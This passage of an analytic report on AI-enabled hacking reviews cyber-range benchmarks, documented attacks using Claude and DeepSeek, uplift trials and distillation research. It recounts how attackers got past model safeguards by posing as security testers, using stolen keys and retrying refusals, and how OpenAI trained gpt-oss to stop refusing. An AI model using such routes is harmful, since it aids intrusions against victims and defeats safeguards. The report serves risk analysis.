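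The gap on exploits is less clear, because AISI's December comparison didn't test them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where K3 had scored 32% in July. But the test has become too easy to show differences between the best models. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Newer flaws may be harder, or models may have done well on the older ones because they had seen descriptions of them in training. If they had, open models' scores on older flaws would also be too high.

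An experiment by Epoch AI shows that open models can now write some complete exploits. When developers of open-source software fix a flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update, revealing roughly where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. It produced working exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fixes were a large hint, so the experiment tested the model's ability to write exploits, not to find flaws. GLM-5.3 still got further than K3 did on Chrome three months earlier, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

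Lambert, who has argued that people exaggerate the danger of open models, accepts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that an open model, GLM-5.3, has reached Mythos Preview's level of ability. That is slightly generous, since Epoch scores GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165. He also points out that a working Firefox exploit does nothing until someone gets the victim to visit a website that contains it.

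### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. No security team is watching or responding, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI built attack routes into The Last Ones and both versions of Doing Life, so there is always something for the model to find. The new ranges also have no cloud services, where many companies keep much of their data. A company with a good security team might stop a model that finishes every range, but a small firm with old software and no security staff would be closer to the test conditions.

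The lack of defenders matters because even the best models seem to be mediocre at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in short exercises the model averaged 100% success at simulated network attacks but only 52% at evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol was considerably worse at the attacks but almost as good at evasion, at 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with its success on Zero Energy, but Irregular and AISI built their targets differently, and AISI's setup error made Zero Energy easier than intended.

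Booz Allen, an American consulting company, scored its models on what they demonstrably did, using records from the network itself. For Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), it set 18 American and Chinese models to attack a company-style network, and averaged two scores:

Cyber Weapon Index = (score for finding flaws + score for progress through the network) / 2

Claude Mythos got 74 and 86, for an index of 80, and was the only model to complete the whole attack. All but one of the 18 models got into the network. These results broadly agree with AISI's, which also show that many models can carry out part of an attack but few can finish one. But Booz Allen, which produced the index, sells cyber services to the US government and concludes from the results that the government must urgently do more in both attack and defence. The equal weighting of the two scores is also arbitrary, and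 Booz Allen has since revised the rankings after testing newer models.

Some features of the tests make open models look weaker than they would be if an attacker used them. AISI says its July setup probably underestimated them slightly, because it didn't try to get the best performance from each one. An attacker with the weights can train the model further on hacking and build better software around it for planning and using tools, which Booz Allen says can greatly increase what a model achieves. AISI also limits how many tokens a model can use. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million, and an attacker could run a cheap open model for much longer.

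The ranges also test models working alone. A criminal who knows something about networks could take over when the model got stuck, then hand the work back. GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps out of 32 is therefore weak evidence of how far a person and the model would get together, and neither AISI nor CAISI has published a test of the two working together.

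## Which real attacks have used AI, and which models did they use?

Company reports and news stories from November 2025 to early December 2026 describe 22 attackers, both groups and individuals, who used AI in real operations. When investigators could name the model, it was most often Anthropic's Claude, followed by DeepSeek. None of these accounts shows that an attack depended on skills copied from another company's model.

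The list isn't complete. Threat reports from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon would add to it. A few of the 22 may be duplicates, because each security company uses its own names for the groups it tracks.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write and run programs, to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

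Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. People picked the targets and approved the important steps, including what to take. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example go together, and so do the longest, people supplied only 3 to 5% of the working time. Anthropic puts their share of effort across the whole campaign much higher, at 10 to 20%, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. Either the examples are unusual or Anthropic measured effort in some other way.

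Claude also made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report includes no evidence for this and no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own. Anthropic may have good reasons for the attribution, since it can see its customers' accounts, but outsiders cannot check those reasons.

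### Other attackers who used Claude

Most people who misuse Claude for hacking do much less with it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work for Anthropic, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Moving through a network this way is a large part of what the cyber ranges test.

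Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much Claude contributed and how much harm resulted or could have. The scores don't measure whether attacks succeeded. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose accounts they knew enough about to classify, so the sample may leave out the people who revealed the least.

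In September 2026 Anthropic published longer accounts of hacking operations that it had stopped since December 2025. The main cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involve five attackers:

| Attacker, according to Anthropic | Targets | AI's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speaker or speakers, probably working for the state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Automated much of the work, while a person chose each target | Took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
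| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software companies and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Did nearly all the work in one 34-hour theft | Took more than a terabyte of data from one company and demanded a ransom |
| Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations | Searched for software flaws and possible targets unattended | Broke into an education company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency |
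| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel booking and finance platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Ran some attacks without supervision | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought at least $1.5 million for it |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets and related bodies | Helped at every stage | Got inside at least 14 of them |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. This time it doesn't say what percentage of the work AI did.

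The evidence about who was responsible is strongest in the Russian espionage case, because Anthropic's findings fit public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian state group, and Microsoft had described one of the attacker's methods in July. Anthropic calls the Changsha case espionage too, but doesn't say that the Chinese state was behind it. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and all of the group's hands-on break-ins were against Chinese victims. That would be strange for a foreign intelligence service. For the activist, Anthropic names a language but no country.

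All five used Claude despite its refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Some used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their requests appeared to come from those customers. The French-speaking activist did this for a month. Criminals buy and sell such keys, and an attacker who has one can use a closed model without identifying themselves or paying.

Anthropic's restrictions seemed to hold for its best models. The company found no hacking by these attackers on Fable or Mythos, only on the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

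### Attackers who used DeepSeek

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the logs of an attacker who relied on DeepSeek. The attacker, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, had connected the model to agent software, which lets a model run commands and carry out long tasks. The agent accidentally put the attacker's entire working folder, including the logs, on the open internet, which gave Unit 42 an unusually full view of the attacker's activity.

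In a session in May, DeepSeek chose which software to attack, looked up known flaws in it, downloaded published exploits and tried to use them. Unit 42 found no human instructions after the first one. DeepSeek didn't get into any of its targets, but the attacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 argues that DeepSeek came close to succeeding, since only the way the targets were set up stopped it. That is fair, although many real systems are set up the same way. Unit 42's claim that the model did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes is harder to believe, because a person with a simple script could do the same work in an afternoon. DeepSeek sampled about 100 addresses, checked roughly 40 and found three that ran vulnerable versions.

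The attacker had also set up Claude, OpenAI's Codex and models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The logs show little use of any of them, although the attacker had turned off Codex's local logging. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed belonged to the attacker. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive.

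This is the best public evidence that weaker safeguards abroad affect which model an attacker picks. But the attacker used DeepSeek's own service rather than running the model privately, so DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account. Unit 42 mentions no sign that it did either, even though the model was attacking systems in China. The public weights made no difference in this case, because a closed model with equally lax supervision would have worked just as well.

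Other attackers used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro to rework exploits and write fake web pages. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes the attackers as Chinese. The security company Hunt.io found the campaign's files on 13 servers in Hong Kong. The campaign targeted government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and financial firms on three continents. The attackers stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan system for citizens' complaints.

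CrowdStrike, an American security company, found four more hacking groups, one working in Chinese, one in Indonesian, one in Russian, and one in a mixture of Spanish and English. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, says they mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. Their campaigns took place between May and August and could run for fairly long periods without human involvement. The group that worked in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. Two of the groups showed less technical skill but still got into several targets.

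The evidence on Chinese state hackers comes mainly from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. It obtained scripts and logs that show government-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploits, and another, Teleboyi, used it to study a company's network. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He said Western models are highly sought-after but take much more effort to misuse.

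The security company TeamT5 says that a Chinese group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company. CyCraft, also a security company, found that a small Chinese business selling hacking software asked ChatGPT for help during an attack on a Western think tank. At least one of that business's customers overlaps with a group that the US Justice Department ties to the Chinese government.

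TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. NDTV's report gives no figures to support this, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often. In August, TeamT5 said it had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, which it thinks costs too much for hackers to run, but Moonshot had released K3 only weeks earlier.

### Attacks with an unnamed model

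In May Google reported the first case it had identified of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that Google's discovery may have prevented this. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says the criminals also made mistakes that probably hindered them. Google doesn't think they used its Gemini models, but nobody has identified the model they did use, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026).

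In August the Israeli AI company Dream described a four-day attack on an Asian government. AI agents had mapped 21 government systems, broken into 85 accounts and taken 2,500 personnel records, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The agents also reached a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies (Lagonsin, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, 2026). Dream wouldn't name the government, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that attackers abroad had used AI against its agencies in July. The ministry said the agencies had "handled" the incident (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026).

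Experts suspect Chinese hackers, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this. The main public clue is that the attackers' internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses (Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*). This is weak evidence on its own, because Singapore also uses Simplified Chinese and an attacker can choose a language to mislead investigators.

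A week later the security company Bitdefender described SilkParasite, a nearly year-long spying campaign against Central Asian governments. Greig (2026), in *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*, reports that the hackers used AI at several points while writing their malicious software. Bitdefender linked them to China through Chinese internet addresses and similarities to another group's software. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, warns that such links could become much harder to draw. Investigators recognise groups partly by the software they reuse, and AI makes it easier to write new software. Earth Krahang, another group that Trend Micro considers aligned with China, used generative AI to improve a published exploit so that it could scan for victims on a large scale (Trend Micro's *2026 H1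 APT Report* (2026)).

The most serious suspected case became public on 4 December, when the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had broken into US government systems with an AI tool called Artex. The systems included the FBI's national crime database, networks at the Agriculture Department and an unclassified system that the CIA uses to analyse public information. Officials were quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the CIA system, but said only that the hackers had likely used Artex on the FBI's database, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They haven't said what the hackers took. The Chinese embassy didn't immediately respond to Reuters, though Beijing generally denies such accusations (AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)).

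A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer as a free tool for organisations to test their own security, and others adapted it for attacks (Faisal, *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports*, 2026). The engineer withdrew it on 8 October, but the FBI says that people still use copies (YAC News, *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says*, 2026). Copies of published model weights can likewise stay in use after the developer withdraws them.

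Artex and OpenClaw are agent software that works with a model, not models themselves. Taiwan's ministry named OpenClaw, which is open source, as an example of what its attackers used. Such software can also work with closed models, and two of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used freely available attack frameworks with Claude. The Artex and Taiwan cases are therefore not evidence that attackers used an open-weight model, although they may well have.

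### How autonomous were the attacks?

Critics say that outsiders can't check reports of autonomous attacks and that the reports exaggerate. The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained after Anthropic's September report that the company says things that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions. That criticism is fair for the report on the September 2025 campaign but less fair for the 2026 report, in which Anthropic published technical traces of several attackers that other investigators can look for in their own records.

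Anthropic's main argument that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work is the speed of the campaign. At its busiest, the campaign sent Claude thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. But ordinary software can send requests that fast, and the attackers had written software to split the campaign into small tasks and hand them to Claude. Much of the planning was therefore in code that people had prepared. Claude's share could be below 80% if that code counts as human work, and Anthropic doesn't say how it counted it.

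The chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center called the Taiwanese case the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government, but Taiwan's digital ministry called it a "hybrid approach" in which hackers combined conventional methods with AI agents. Dream, which discovered the attack, benefits if governments believe they face a new kind of threat.

The Zhuhai attacker's record also supports the sceptics, since DeepSeek failed on its own while the person succeeded. Guru and colleagues' finding that so few banned users had Claude move through a network supports them too. But DeepSeek is weaker than Claude at long attacks, and the data on banned accounts ends in March 2026. By September, Anthropic reported that AI directly carried out or coordinated attacks in most of the operations it described. CrowdStrike, which doesn't sell any of the models involved, also found four groups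 whose campaigns could run for long periods without a person. The exact percentages are doubtful, but several independent investigators have now seen models carry out parts of real intrusions.

Highly autonomous attacks aren't necessarily harmful. Anthropic says people directed every step in several of the most serious cases it found. In most cases where investigators describe how people and AI divided the work, people still chose the victims and decided what to do with the stolen data.

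### Sorting the cases by model

| Model | Attackers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| American closed model with safeguards | The September 2025 campaign, the five in Anthropic's 2026 report, Slime22, the hacking software business | 8 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | The Hong Kong servers, CrowdStrike's four groups | 5 |
| Mainly an open-weight model | The Zhuhai attacker, Grimfengxi, Teleboyi, probably Huapi | 4 |
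| Model whose hacking skills are known to come from copying | None | 0 |
| Not named | Google's criminals, the Taiwan attack, SilkParasite, Earth Krahang, the Artex breaches | 5 |

The groups CrowdStrike reported on used Claude and DeepSeek, but some may have used only one of them. The July break-in at Hugging Face doesn't belong in the table because it came from OpenAI's own models during a test, not from an attacker.

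The count is zero even though the US government says that DeepSeek copied American models. If that accusation were enough to count a model as copied, up to nine of the 22 attackers would have used one. But neither Anthropic nor the US agencies listed hacking among the skills that DeepSeek sought. In the Zhuhai case, the best documented of the nine, DeepSeek's model searched the internet, read other people's code and ran it. The company could have taught its model those skills without Claude's answers. Showing that copying mattered would require an attack that the model could help with only because of what it had learned from an American model, and nobody has published such a case.

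Some attackers in the table used DeepSeek, a foreign model, and two sets of investigators say its weak safeguards are part of the reason. But more used Claude, which has much stronger safeguards and was probably better at hacking. Attackers evidently don't need a model without safeguards if they can trick a safeguarded one or use someone else's account.

### What the record misses

Anthropic supplied six of the 22 cases, and all six involve Claude, because a company can see how people use its own service but not what they do elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges this limit of its 2025 report. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will also make its own model look more popular with criminals than a model from a rival such as DeepSeek, which has published nothing comparable.

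The order changes when Anthropic's six cases are excluded. Investigators named the model for 11 of the remaining attackers. DeepSeek appears in up to nine of those cases, and American models in up to seven. But this smaller set is also biased, toward Chinese-speaking attackers, who could be expected to use Chinese models. Many of the attackers spoke Chinese, and four of the cases come from one Taiwanese company that studies Chinese hackers.

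Investigators also found at least six of the 11 because the attackers had left their files where anyone could read them. A more careful attacker who ran an open model on private machines would leave no records with a provider or on an exposed server. The victim might find the break-in and even the malicious software, but those rarely show which model the attacker used. Investigators at Bitdefender and Google could tell that someone had used AI, but neither company named the model. Lee (2026) argues more generally in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

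The number of recorded cases depends on how often attacks become public as well as on how many there are:

recorded cases = actual cases × share that becomes public

The table has eight attackers who used only closed models and four who used mainly open ones. Suppose that one in ten of each kind becomes public. There were then 80 of the first and 40 of the second. If only one in a hundred of the second kind becomes public, there were 400 of them, five times as many as used closed models. Nobody has measured either share, so the same record fits both possibilities. (These numbers are only an illustration, and even the first pair may be far too low.)

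Hidden use is not necessarily huge. Exposed servers give a partial check, because investigators who find one can see which models the attacker used without the provider's help. Most of the models on the servers of CrowdStrike's four groups were versions of Claude. If attackers had already moved to open models in large numbers, those servers would probably contain mainly open models. However, four groups are a small sample, and attackers careless enough to leave a server exposed may choose models differently from other attackers.

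The record also lags behind the models. Most of these attacks happened before September 2026, and the newest open model investigators have named is DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is much weaker on long attacks than the best open models of late 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only in November. Even if criminals began using it at once, the first reports might not appear until well into 2027.

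### Military research on distilled models

State hackers' use of DeepSeek is fairly well supported, since TeamT5 has logs of it. The claim that China's armed forces use models copied from American ones relies on research papers. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of these papers and concluded that distilled models "are either already being used, or are proposed to be used" in surveillance, military work and hacking. For hacking, the papers show only proposed use.

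The clearest results are laboratory experiments with old American models. A military unit that may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, trained small models on GPT-3.5's output, and these models summarised computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, improved a model with answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT. These papers show that people with military and police ties can copy a model's useful skills from its answers, but neither paper describes an attack on a network.

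The paper closest to offensive use is a survey from the army's engineering university. It proposes, but does not build, small, fast tools distilled from known ways of getting around AI models' safeguards. These tools would attack other AI models, not computer networks.

The Jamestown Foundation makes a stronger claim about a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. Cheung writes that the institute has used distillation to build tools for collecting intelligence, detecting malicious software and tracing attacks. But judging by its title, the source Cheung cites is a survey of how others apply language models to threat analysis, and such a survey wouldn't normally show that the institute had built anything. Detecting malicious software and tracing attacks are also mainly defensive.

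Surveillance research is closer to practical use. Engineers at the same company distilled models small enough to run inside street cameras and recognise faces in a crowd. They seem to have started from Chinese models, as did most of the public security research that Cheung found. In the one public security example that involves Claude, researchers at a university with roots in the weapons industry built a program for sorting text and suggested it could monitor social media.

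Some of the review's sources don't match its claims. It cites a paper about classifying text on limited hardware for a method of removing the hidden marks that can reveal copying, and at least two other footnotes are mixed up in the same way. It also presents one paper as an attempt to hide distillation from the teacher model's owner. Judging by its title, that paper instead uses distillation to hide a backdoor planted in a model that several parties train together. The evidence that military researchers are working to conceal copying is therefore weaker than the review suggests.

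Cheung points out that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after researchers finish it, so the papers show only the minimum that China could do. This delay is a good reason to assume that Chinese researchers can now copy newer models. It is weak evidence about whether military hackers use the results, and a unit that did use them against foreign networks would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

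## How much do these models add to what attackers could already do?

Nobody has measured how much open-weight models add to what attackers could achieve without them. The few controlled studies compare people with AI to people without it. People gained little from the chatbots of 2025, but experienced testers gained a great deal from a cheap open model in 2026.

Written as a formula, marginal uplift is:

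marginal uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

An attacker without the newest open model can still use ordinary hacking tools and ready-made exploits, or pay someone who has the skill. Older open models remain available because nobody can withdraw them. Attackers can also use closed models if they can get an account and get past the safeguards. The newest open model adds only what it can do beyond the best of these options, so it can help some attackers a lot and others not at all.

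Tse and colleagues reason that an open model adds very little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, but they find that most evaluations still don't compare a model's abilities with those already available. One reason is that the comparison needs an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the baseline is a world where attackers make no significant use of AI. That works for estimating AI's overall effect, but it would overstate what one new model adds, because attackers already have other models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats how much risk open models add compared with closed ones as an open question.

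### Trials with people

The largest trial found little uplift. AISI commissioned it from RAND, an American research organisation, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of linked tasks. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

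Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the share who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained people. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect. Splitting 157 people by AI access and into just two skill levels leaves about 40 per group, and with so few people an 18-point gap could easily be chance.

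The novices' gains came mostly at the start of an attack, where AI seems to have given them some basic skills or the motivation to continue. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three times or more.

RAND's results were out of date within months. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The human participants had been given eight hours. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung.

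This second study didn't measure uplift directly, because the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting novices. One model also saved time by building on progress another had left on the target, so some results may be inflated. But the change is too large for these problems to explain. In 2025 a novice had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out. By the following spring, an agent could do most of the work. Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model, but the open GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's narrow tasks in June, so novices could probably have got similar help from an open model by the summer.

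*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the only one of these trials that used an open-weight model. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing (breaking into a network with the owner's permission), and randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. Everyone spent eight hours attacking identical copies of a simulated network from a machine equipped for the job. The AI group used Claude Code running DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The researchers also ran the model once by itself, and experts scored every weakness that the testers or the model demonstrated.

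| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The last row matters most for real attacks, because valuable data is usually on internal machines. AI raised the share of testers who reached those machines by 50 percentage points, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be between about 24 and 76 points. The AI cost about $7.50 per tester.

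The model scored well alone but never got inside, because it kept working on a target that led nowhere. People got further by redirecting it. When the model concluded that it was out of options, one tester asked for a wider search, and the model then found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. Tests of models working alone, which make up most of the public evidence on open models, would miss the effect of human redirection.

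The 50-point gap compares people using DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with people who had no language model, so it still doesn't measure the model's marginal uplift. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with testing experience, mostly in China, and 95% had used language models for testing in the past year. Most attackers can presumably also get an older open model or a Claude account, so the new model's uplift for them would be smaller. The researchers chose DeepSeek V4.1-Flash partly because it rarely refuses requests during authorised testing. That suggests a stricter model would have been less useful, but they didn't compare the two.

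Hacking contests provide weaker evidence. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. The AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams, according to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that less skilled teams had weaker results with AI, the opposite of RAND's tentative finding that novices gained most. The company didn't assign AI at random, so the AI teams may have already differed from the others. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 contest participants who worked with AI, but had no comparison group.

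None of these studies was a trial of marginal uplift, which would randomly give some people the new open model, others an older open model, and others a closed model with its safeguards on.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI came closer to the right comparison in August 2025, while deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a capable attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further on 264 hacking challenges. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model already on sale.

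The extra training barely helped. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on the hacking tests, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time and tools poorly. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and OpenAI published the weights.

For hacking, this conclusion depends on how easily an attacker could have used o3 instead. On the hacking tests, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so an attacker who used it would have given up little except privacy. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI, an American company, published refused none of the hacking tasks it was tested on, and the same was later true of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss added little to existing open models, but it had tested those models only on biology, so it had little evidence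 that this was true for hacking.

Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases can each look harmless but add up to a large increase in risk. If each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the previous one, ten releases raise it by 30 points.

The argument that an attacker might as well use a closed model is weaker than it was in 2025. The best open models can now take over a small simulated company network, though on different tests from OpenAI's. Some closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, have become harder to misuse, while open models' resistance to misuse has changed less. In July, AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

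### States

State hackers have the least to gain from a new model on any one attack, because they can often succeed without it. The smaller advantage among the top contest teams fits this, and so does Yu and colleagues' trial, where the best individual score was 158 without AI and 135 with it.

States can gain more from scale. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to run many more operations. A team that can handle 20 targets a year might handle 60 if a model does the routine work. It would then break into far more targets, even if its chance of success against each one hardly changed.

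Publishing the weights probably adds almost nothing for the Chinese government's hackers. The National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to assist intelligence work, so these hackers can get unreleased models anyway. A government without its own AI industry has more to gain from open weights, because its hackers would otherwise have to send their requests to a foreign company.

### Criminals

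Through 2025, ordinary cybercriminals found AI much less useful than the headlines suggested. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 underground forum discussions started between November 2022 and December 2025, and studied about 3,200 of them closely. People who could already program used AI to save time, mostly on ordinary coding. Beginners got more out of scripts written by others than out of AI. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw.

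They also found that safeguards made a difference. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the closed models' safeguards had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open models, but found them slower, less capable and expensive to run. Many also said DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than the American models. Resold accounts for mainstream chatbots were popular, which suggests many still saw closed models as their best option.

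Forums are a poor guide to organised gangs, and people who make money from a method have reason to keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would have advertised any real advantage. That was a fair point about 2025, but open models no longer have many of the faults that forum users disliked. The best ones are far more capable, and hosting companies rent them out cheaply. A gang that used to pay a specialist for each break-in can now pay very little for many attempts. It would gain mainly by attacking more victims at lower cost, including small firms that weren't worth the effort before.

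### People with little skill

People with little skill could gain the most in proportion, because they start from almost nothing. One example is a hacker in Ethiopia, who isn't among the 22 attackers counted earlier. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security firm OALABS found that he had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often giving vague instructions and letting the model fill in the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models objected ten times, and he got past every objection.

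He did all of this with closed models, so an open one would have added little to his chance of breaking in. It also wouldn't have prevented his carelessness. He edited his CV on the server he was attacking from, and investigators learned his name, where he lived and where he had studied.

### What else an attacker needs

A better model may not help attackers stay hidden. OpenAI estimated that the specially trained gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. That many tries may be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but on a live network they would probably attract attention. Even the best closed models are much better at breaking in than at hiding. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the people with AI made 505 attempts on targets they had been told to leave alone, while those without it made 8. Such attempts would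 give a real company's security team more to notice.

An attacker also needs a target with a weakness that the model can exploit, and such weaknesses may be getting easier to find. Lambert describes a flood of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", and reports that security teams were struggling to keep up. Each disclosure helps defenders who install the update quickly, but it also helps attackers break into systems that haven't been updated yet.

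Running the largest open models privately also takes expensive hardware, and a host that rents them out may keep records.

Criminals must then turn access into money. Hughes and colleagues describe cashing out, administration and dealing with customers as major obstacles to growth in cybercrime. If a gang can launder the proceeds of only five ransoms a month, a model that doubles its break-ins won't double its income.

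### A worked example

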